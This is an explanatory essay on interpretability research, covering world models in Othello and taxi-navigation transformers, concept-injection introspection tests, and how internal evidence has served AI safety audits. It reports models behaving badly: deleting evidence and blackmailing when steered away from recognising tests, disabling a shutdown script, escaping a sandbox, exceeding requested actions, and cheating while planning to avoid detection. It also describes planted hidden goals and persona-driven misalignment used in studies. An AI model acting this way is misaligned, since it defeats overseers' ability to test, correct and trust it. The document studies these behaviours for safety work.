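Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to cover attention, which the original graphs had left unexplained. They split an attention head's relevance score for an earlier position into contributions from pairs of features:

score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · W gⱼ)

Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the activation and direction of feature i at the attending position, and bⱼ and gⱼ are those of feature j at the position the head might attend to. W comes from the head's weights. A large term shows that the pair of features i and j drew the head's attention.

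The method helped explain the model's answer to the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where the earlier graphs had failed. "Correct answer" features were active at 1945, and certain attention heads attended to options with these features. The researchers could change the model's choice by suppressing the features at 1945 and adding them at a wrong option. They still couldn't trace in detail how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

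The researchers then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They found one set of attention heads that responded when the colour and the fruit matched (concordance heads) and another that responded when they didn't (discordance heads). Adding a feature for red and suppressing one for yellow moved attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

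The same heads helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first computed 23. It seemed to use features for numbers that go up in fives, which matched the 5 in the sum. Similarly, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without working out the product.

Joshua Batson, a co-author, told MIT Technology Review that a model that contradicts itself is drawing on different parts of itself. He compared it to a book that calls pizza the best food on one page and pasta on another, where it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. The experiment supports a limited version of this claim, that if a model uses one mechanism to produce a fact and another to check it, the two may disagree. But the experiment did not show the model contradicting itself, because it answered correctly about both yellow and red bananas.

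Kamath and colleagues found that the match between banana and yellow raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while banana and red did the reverse. The claims about yellow and red bananas therefore went through much the same comparison, and different heads passed on the result. Press accounts went further, with Jeffrey writing in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* that the model treated the two claims as fundamentally different kinds of problem.

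### A board inside a network

In 2022 Kenneth Li, David Bau, Martin Wattenberg and others published the best-known evidence for a world model. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The network never saw a board or the rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the researchers withheld all games with a particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, from its training. The network still played legal moves in those games, which it could not have memorised.

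Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks, were right 88–98% of the time, according to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a later re-test. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were right 76–79% of the time on the synthetic games. Li and colleagues also altered the activations to represent a different board, and the network's moves changed to match.

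The gap between the two kinds of probe was partly due to the labels. The first probes looked for black and white discs, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. This suits a network that has to predict both players' moves. A direction for the current player's discs stands for black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for black can't use it consistently. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that linear probes with the new labels exceeded 99% accuracy from the end of the fourth layer onwards. Nanda and his colleagues could also change the network's moves by adding or subtracting these directions.

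A high probe score can be misleading, because many discs never flip and a probe could get those right from the list of moves alone. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compares the probes' scores with the score from assuming that no disc ever flips. The evidence for a world model is strongest when the probes use the labels "mine" and "yours".

Networks can also represent the board without using that information to choose moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller versions. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read board information from one-layer networks, but changing that information didn't change their moves in the expected way. A four-layer network did use the information. The rhyming studies also found that models can store information without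 using it.

The main challenge to the Othello result came from researchers who studied how the network computes the board state. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 LessWrong post, describes the network as a collection of local rules. One such rule might be that if a player has just placed a disc on a particular square, and the next square holds an opponent's disc with one of the player's own beyond it, the opponent's disc flips. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) accept that Othello-GPT uses a variety of brittle heuristics and conclude that its world model explains only part of its behaviour.

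The two descriptions are compatible because the network can represent the board and use that world model while computing it with heuristics. Othello's rule for flipping discs is local, so a large enough set of local rules could track the board very well. But in positions the heuristics don't cover, the network may make mistakes that a program with the real rules would not.

A network can represent the present board without looking ahead, but Jenner and colleagues found evidence in 2024 that a chess-playing network does look ahead. Its choice of move depended partly on internal representations of later moves. The network was a chess engine, not a language model, but the result shows that a network can learn to look ahead without anyone programming it to search. Ma and Rui cite the finding as background to their work on rhymes.

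### A map of Manhattan

How often a model makes legal moves in a game is a poor test of whether it has a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs tall, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

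They proposed two stricter tests. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same situation, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, two sequences lead to different situations, and if a continuation is legal in only one of them, the model should accept it only after the sequence that leads to that situation.

The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Some rides followed the shortest path, some a slightly disturbed version of it, and some wandered at random. All the models looked excellent at first. Their next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from their activations. The new tests gave very different results:

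| Training rides | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Disturbed shortest paths | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% |

When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, it contained impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist.

The model trained on shortest paths completed 99% of its rides without detours, but only 66% when, at 1% of steps, the researchers forced it to take the legal turn it rated least likely. Its training rides averaged about 41 tokens, and the chance of getting through 41 steps without a detour is 0.99⁴¹, or about 66%. The model therefore seems to have failed after almost any detour. The model trained on random walks was much more robust, completing 51% of its rides even with detours at 75% of steps.

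Language models did badly on similar tests. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated, but it often accepted different continuations after two sets of clues that meant the same thing, scoring only 21% on this measure, called compression. Scores for these models, which date from 2024 or earlier, are weak evidence about current ones.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk model. They averaged the model's activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average to get a direction for that intersection. For 99.6% of the intersections they observed, these directions identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time.

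To find out whether the model used this map, they placed the taxi one move from its destination. They then edited an activation h so that it represented another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction:

h′ = h + 1.5·u(new) − 1.5·u(old)

The model chose the move that would be right from the new intersection in 93% of 200 trials. It did so in 8% of trials when the researchers added a random intersection instead, and never when they made no edit. They also found a "goal compass", a representation of the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

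The researchers trace the errors to superposition, since the model squeezes thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations. On familiar rides, the signal for the right intersection is strong enough. When a ride is already long but still far from its destination, which is rare in the training data, that signal weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger. The model then makes a move that would be legal somewhere else. Even for pairs of routes that failed the compression test, the researchers could read the correct shared intersection from the activations at the end of both routes, and the failures came later, on difficult continuations.

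If this account is right, strengthening the signal for the true position should improve performance, and it did. Legal rides in one test rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, successful detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 52% to 69%. Many failures remained, though, so a weak signal at the one layer that was strengthened may not be the whole explanation.

This reply holds only for the random-walk model. In the models trained on shortest paths and disturbed shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections. Those models had a goal compass but little of the map. The amount of training data can't fully explain the difference. The disturbed-path model was as large as the random-walk model and had ten times as many rides as the shortest-path model, yet its map was hardly better than the shortest-path model's. For a model trained only on efficient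 routes, a sense of direction and some common routes are usually enough, so a full map adds little.

The Othello models that Vafa and colleagues tested show a similar pattern. The model trained on random legal games passed both tests and coped with forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed. The amount of data may matter more here, since *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) lists about 133,000 championship games in its data and nearly 24 million synthetic ones.

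### Predicting orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, and it predicted the orbits well. They then trained it further on related tasks, such as predicting the forces on the planets. The model did not apply Newton's laws to these tasks, although a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have adapted to them easily. It seemed to have learned rules that were useful for little besides predicting orbits.

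The test is demanding because it measures how well a model can apply its knowledge to a new task. A model that fails may still represent something useful but not use it, as the taxi model sometimes fails to use its map. But accurate predictions alone don't justify looking for new physics inside such a model.

The same researchers found that sequence models tend to group situations that allow the same next moves, and took this as a sign of shallow learning. Beckmann and colleagues saw the same grouping in the taxi model, but the model could still tell individual intersections apart. The grouping even helped, because when the model confused two similar intersections, its next move was usually legal at both. This weakens the general case for treating grouping as a sign of shallow learning, but it doesn't address the result on orbits. The taxi model's world has a fixed number of intersections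 and entirely predictable moves, and Beckmann and colleagues leave more complicated worlds to future research.

### Noticing an injected concept

Claude's account of how it did addition was wrong, but models' reports about themselves may still be accurate in other cases. In 2025, Jack Lindsey tested some of these reports directly by adding a concept's direction to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought (Lindsey 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). The directions came from 50 random words, such as "dust" and "poetry". A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then identified the concept correctly.

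It matters whether the model reports an injection before naming the injected concept, because steering a model towards "love" makes it likely to write the word. If someone asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without detecting anything. To report the injection first, the model needs some other sign that its activations have changed.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes can't explain the result. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of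 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's own reply and, instead of asking about injections, asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also added the direction for bread to the activations before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text it could read.

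In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reproduced the basic effect in large open models, but the models could often detect that something was wrong without reliably identifying what. This fits one of Lindsey's controls, in which Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials after strong injections of random directions with no known meaning. A model may have some way to detect unusual activations, and the injected concept may separately make the right word more likely. That would explain how a model could give some correct answers without reading the content of its own state.

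In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms in open models. Lindsey advised on that study, so it is not a fully independent check. Base models lacked the ability, which, according to Macar, emerged when developers trained them to prefer some responses over others. Lindsey similarly found that base models had many false alarms and no net success.

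Even at its best, this ability is far too unreliable for anyone to learn how a model works by asking it. Injected concepts are also artificial, so a model that can detect them may still have no access to the steps it normally uses to add two numbers.

### Where the words fit

What Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the Dallas question can fairly be called "reasoning", because there was an intermediate step and changing it changed the answer as logic would require. The word also fits the two paths the model uses to add, even though people don't add that way. But it goes too far to treat a model's written explanation as a record of its reasoning, or to assume that a model that reasons through one question has reasoned through a similar one.

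The term "world model" fits Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi model because each has an accurate representation of its situation, and changing that representation changes its moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg intend their definition to cover approximate models too, so the representation can contain mistakes. The term fits the shortest-path models much less well, even though they navigate almost perfectly when nothing interferes, which shows that good performance is not enough for the term to apply.

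Both successes involve networks that learned only about a small, closed world. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, took the Othello result as evidence that large language models build world models and have some understanding of the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts this if "understanding" means using a world model within the domain the researchers tested. It doesn't follow that the system can learn new distinctions as a child can, or that a model trained on the whole internet has one consistent picture of everything it has read about.

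Evidence from large models suggests that their internal structure is real but patchy. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same addition feature in sums, tables and citations, the kind of sharing that a common model of a subject would require. But researchers found no sign that the model uses a stored colour for bananas when it checks a claim about them. They could learn more by altering whatever makes the model answer that bananas are yellow, then asking it whether "bananas are yellow" is true. If it still answered yes, the two answers would depend on separate knowledge, and Batson's comparison with a book would have much stronger support.

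## What curiosity-led work has contributed to safety

The studies of rhyming, addition and street maps show that researchers can learn how a network works, but not that this knowledge makes AI safer. Better evidence comes from cases in which people looked inside a model while working on a safety problem, or found something there that later proved relevant to one. In each case it matters what question started the work, whether the researchers had to look inside the model, whether a simpler method would have worked as well, and whether anyone acted on the result.

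### A model that recognised its tests

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on the model's test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability. Some of these tests examined a suspiciously good result. Anthropic had given the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. In one, the model has been leaking a company's techniques to students and can delete the evidence before a compliance scan. The model didn't misbehave in any of the 100 scenarios, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

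Such a score could mean that the model behaves well, or that it does so only when it recognises a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. The model's replies were enough to raise this suspicion, but measuring the effect required changing whether the model treated a scenario as a test without changing the scenario itself.

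According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Jack Lindsey's team started out by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They found that it blackmailed people more often. For the system card, they collected 14 directions that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, including one for fake or suspicious content that had become much more active on such scenarios over the course of training. The other four were differences in activations between paired short prompts. In one pair, one prompt described the model as an AI undergoing testing and the other described it as an AI having a conversation.

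The team subtracted one direction at a time, at every token. All 14 made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in up to 8–9% of scenarios, although most produced misbehavior rates between 0 and 5%. In the compliance scenario, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

The steering itself might have caused the bad behaviour, since a strong enough push in any direction can damage a model. To check, the team steered with ten random autoencoder features at the same strength. None produced a misaligned action in roughly 1,000 runs, so chance or an arbitrary disturbance can't explain the jump to 8 or 9 in 100. But the team matched the control's strength only to the autoencoder features, so the control is less convincing for the best method, which according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* used a direction from a pair of prompts.

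Anthropic also worries that a direction might mix evaluation awareness with ethics, so that subtracting it weakens both. The company thinks this is unlikely, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but it can't rule it out. Another worry is that steering may have stopped the model from considering whether deleting the files was right, or simply made it reason less well. The steered model deleted them without discussing the decision, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves.

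The effect also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, and in scenarios about financial crime it stayed at zero. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones, so the new model did better even when steered. The team also tuned the steering strength to make effects as visible as possible, and 8–9% was the highest of 14 results. The 8–9% result is good evidence that test recognition accounted for part of the perfect score, but it doesn't reliably show how often the model would misbehave in real use.

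The obvious alternative was to make the tests more realistic, which Anthropic also recommends. The Google DeepMind team doubts that this will be enough, because more capable models will probably still recognise the tests. Among the internal methods, a simple pair of prompts worked as well as the far more elaborate autoencoder. The autoencoder was still useful, because its feature for fake or suspicious content was one of the two most effective directions in longer, multi-turn audits. Anthropic released the model and reported that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests.

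### The Assistant and other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) report the results of the open-ended project that began by asking what the Assistant is. They had three open models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answer 240 questions designed to bring out differences between the characters. They then averaged the activations for each character and found the direction along which these averages differed most. In all three models, fantastical characters were at one end of this direction, and characters like reviewers and consultants were at the other, near the default Assistant. The team defined the "Assistant axis" as the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average for the characters.

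During conversations, models stayed near the Assistant end of this axis when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when a simulated user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. Models that had drifted were more likely to answer harmful requests, though the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Harmfulness also depended on the persona, since the demon gave harmful answers more often than the angel even though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

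To hold a model in place, the researchers limited how far its activations could fall along the axis:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed along v. If h·v is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to bring the activation up to τ. Ordinary steering changes the activation at every token, whereas this "activation capping" changes it only when h·v is below τ.

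The team tested capping on jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a model break its rules, here by giving it a character who would comply. These worked between 65% and 89% of the time on the three unmodified models. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in the two models on which the team tried it, without making them worse at following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. At those success rates, roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks would still work after a 60% cut. The team chose the best layers and limits using the same jailbreaks, so the benefit may be smaller on new ones. The team did not compare capping with more safety training or a separate filter, which might do as well.

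This is the clearest example of curiosity leading to a safety method, because the researchers started with no task in mind. They demonstrated the method on open models, but no one has yet shown that it works in a product.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI also arrived at the idea of characters, but they started from a known fault, emergent misalignment, and studied its causes (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For instance, after they trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

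The team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after such training, and picked out the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They then steered with each one. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed it. The team proposes that the model had learned many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice makes a bad character more active, because such a character would give bad advice. The model then shows that character's other behaviour as well.

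Later work supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in models that had been behaving normally. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

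OpenAI's researchers could have partly explained the misalignment without examining the models' internal features. Reasoning models that they had rewarded for bad answers sometimes wrote that they were adopting a "bad boy persona". Correcting the misalignment didn't depend on the features either. In one model, 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce it to 0.1%.

The feature was most useful as an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the behavioural test. That test detected misalignment only once bad examples reached 25% of the training data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored zero on the test.

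Wang and colleagues knew which feature to watch, however, because they already had a visible fault and a test for it. When they ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, but somebody would have had to read the list and recognise its importance. They acknowledge that finding an unknown fault would be harder. They still report that the autoencoder led them to the relevant directions faster than simpler methods did, which makes this one of the best results for sparse autoencoders in safety research.

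The findings of separate projects partly agree. Lu and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma began to speak in a mystical, theatrical way when steered far from the Assistant persona. Anthropic found that a feature for mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters became less active during Claude Sonnet 4.5's later training. Nobody had set out to compare these results, which came from different models and partly different methods.

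### Searching for a planted goal

Emergent misalignment is easy to notice, but the hidden goal in the exercise that the Google DeepMind team recommends was harder to find. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the exercise with four teams of investigators and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The model's goal was to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers during training. It had been trained on documents about 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for answers that recommend films, and had learned to exploit them and conceal that it was doing so.

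*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that methods from that exercise informed Anthropic's later audits of its commercial models.

Sheshadri and colleagues' replication on Llama 3.3 70B produced internal evidence that was promising but ambiguous. In the original exercise, two unusual ways of prompting the model revealed something about its flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. They almost never worked on the replica after the researchers trained it to resist questioning. But one autoencoder feature was active both when the replica read the documents about the flaws and when it added an unnecessary decimal point, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. An investigator might have used this to connect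 these odd habits. However, the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers, who already knew the goal, aren't sure it would have helped someone who didn't.

Ordinary prompting did better in a larger comparison. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of Llama. An AI agent questioned each version, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

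With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools, which used another model to write many varied prompts for the target, raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. For that group, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any group, and steering models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

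These figures depend on the agent as well as the tools. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and sometimes failed to use a tool, or got relevant evidence from one but couldn't work out a correct guess. A skilled person or a stronger model might do better with the same evidence.

The results also depend on how readily a model reveals its planted behavior. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model mentioned its planted bias and how often an auditor succeeded without internal tools. In *AuditBench*, internal tools that had helped with the easier models often made the agent do worse on those with stronger training against confession, where one would expect such tools to be useful.

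Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, show that an auditor can identify overt saboteurs from behaviour alone. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic and gave them to a human auditor along with two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts for the audit, and with its help the auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores singled out only one saboteur, because the signs of sabotage in individual transcripts got lost among thousands of others, so a person had to read the most suspicious ones. However, the saboteurs hadn't learned to hide and sometimes stated their aim in their reasoning, so the result provides little evidence about whether an audit would catch a model that conceals its intentions.

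### Discovery and detection

Sparse autoencoders have been better at revealing things nobody was looking for than at detecting things researchers could already describe. For example, Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso were studying false answers when they came across features for known and unknown entities. Steering with these features could make a model invent answers or say "I don't know" to a question it could easily answer.

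The pair could hardly have found these features from the model's outputs alone, because a refusal to answer doesn't reveal what triggered it. But the discovery didn't lead directly to the best detector of invented answers. Google DeepMind credits Obeso and colleagues with state-of-the-art probes for that purpose and attributes their success to a specially built dataset. Once the researchers knew what they wanted to detect, good examples and a simple classifier worked better.

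The Google DeepMind team trained probes on autoencoder features, hoping they would do better on unfamiliar data. A probe that used a few readable features should rely on the concept itself instead of accidental patterns in the training examples. But the probes mostly did no better. One possible reason is that an autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, and a probe trained on its features can't use the information it loses. The team also got poor results using autoencoders for unlearning, which means making a model forget chosen knowledge.

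The team learned more from these failures than from its earlier work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team had spent months making autoencoders more accurate for a given number of active features, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be to be useful. Comparing them with simple probes answered a practical question. The team still recommends simple probes, which have worked well for detecting misuse of leading models. They reuse numbers that a model computes anyway, so they need little enough extra computation to run constantly.

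The team studied shutdown resistance without needing the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve mathematics problems one at a time by typing commands into a computer. Partway through, it learned that if it asked for the next problem, a script would shut it down. It could disable the script, and sometimes did, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. This looks like self-preservation, a motive that safety researchers worry about.

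The researchers first read Gemini's reasoning and found that it had trouble reconciling contradictory instructions. It couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down, and it sometimes prioritized the problems. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. They stopped there because they had planned to try more demanding methods only if these failed.

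Written reasoning can be misleading, as Claude's account of its addition shows, but the researchers used Gemini's reasoning only as a hypothesis, which they tested by changing the prompt. The result is convincing for this model in this situation, but it may not hold for other models or situations. If another model kept disabling the script after the same clarification, confusion about priorities would not explain its behaviour, and there would be more reason to examine its internals.

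### Internal evidence in 2026

Anthropic used internal evidence much more widely when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the system card, Anthropic monitored activations at scale in transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. It also investigated aggressive actions and found that blocking some features unexpectedly made the model more aggressive.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes alarming behaviour by early versions of Mythos. One escaped from a restricted computing environment and publicised how it had done so, and another shut down more jobs than its user had asked for. People could observe this behaviour without looking inside the model, but Anthropic's interpretability tools also found features related to concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion.

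One striking example came from natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. Anthropic reports that when Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions showed it considering how to avoid detection. This kind of evidence could distinguish scheming from confusion, since a model that broke a rule by mistake would have no reason to hide it. But the descriptions are sometimes guesses. Anthropic's case would be stronger if researchers suppressed the activations behind the description and the model then stopped hiding its cheating.

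Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public at first. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes the decision to the model's hacking ability, which would have let attackers break into every major operating system and browser. Testers can measure that ability by watching what the model does. Evidence from inside the model added to Anthropic's understanding of the risks, but the public account gives no sign that it was the reason for holding the model back.

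The same tools, natural language autoencoders, had a clearer effect on a more mundane problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English questions in other languages, and nobody knew why. The autoencoders helped researchers find the training data responsible. A reply in the wrong language is hardly dangerous, but investigators would want to trace a dangerous fault in the same way, from the symptom to its cause in the training data, where developers can fix it.

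Anthropic now routinely measures evaluation awareness. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it had made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

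cheema objects that the system card contains little about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because someone deciding whether to trust an audit needs to know how the model would have behaved without the awareness, and the number of affected transcripts doesn't show this. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 was at least an attempt to find out. Anthropic gives somewhat more information in the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, reporting that the model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

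### Comparing the cases

| Case | Question that started it | Was looking inside needed? | Did a simpler method do as well? | Who acted on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 | What if the model treats a test as real use? | Yes, to change awareness but not the scenario | A pair of prompts matched the autoencoder | Anthropic, in its release assessment |
| Assistant axis | What is the Assistant? | Yes | Unclear, as the comparison was with unmodified models | Researchers, on open models |
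| Persona features | Why does narrow bad training spread? | For early warning, but not for repair | For repair, 120 good examples were enough | OpenAI researchers, who proposed a warning system |
| Planted goal | Can investigators find a hidden goal? | Useful, but not always necessary | Varied prompting did better in *AuditBench* | Anthropic, in later audits |
| Known and unknown entities | Why do models invent facts? | Yes, for the discovery | For detection, probes with purpose-built data | Google DeepMind, as evidence about methods |
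| Autoencoder probes | Do readable features generalise better? | Yes, for any probe | Yes, ordinary probes | Google DeepMind, which cut back the work |
| Gemini and shutdown | Is the model misaligned or confused? | No | Yes, reading its reasoning and changing the prompt | Google DeepMind, in its advice to start simple |
| Mythos Preview's cheating | What lay behind the cheating? | Yes, for the evidence of concealment | Unclear | Anthropic, in its investigation |
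| Opus 4.6's wrong languages | Why does it switch language? | It helped | Unclear | Anthropic, which traced the training data |

Only the Assistant project was curiosity-led in the strict sense of having no task in view. The steering work also began with curiosity about what would happen, but in a setting that already mattered for safety. Most of the other projects began as attempts to solve a practical problem or test a method. This classification may understate the contribution of curiosity, because the tools these projects used often came from earlier, more exploratory research. It also omits the resources spent on that earlier research, including on projects that produced no useful tool.

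These cases are far from a random sample. A team that explores for two months and finds nothing rarely writes a paper about it, so no failed counterparts to the Assistant project are visible. Companies choose which incidents to disclose, and most of the favourable evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI employees describing their own work. The main negative results come from a Google DeepMind team that had a reason to emphasise them, because it was explaining why it changed direction. The team also says it simplified its project histories, so the opening questions may have been less tidy at the time.

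Interpretability researchers tend to pick problems where they expect activations to help, which also biases the comparison towards their methods. Planted behaviours avoid some of this bias because somebody knows the right answer, but how researchers plant them strongly influences which tools succeed. A fair comparison would require a set of real incidents, chosen before anyone knew their causes, with separate teams investigating each incident, some with access to the model's activations and some without.
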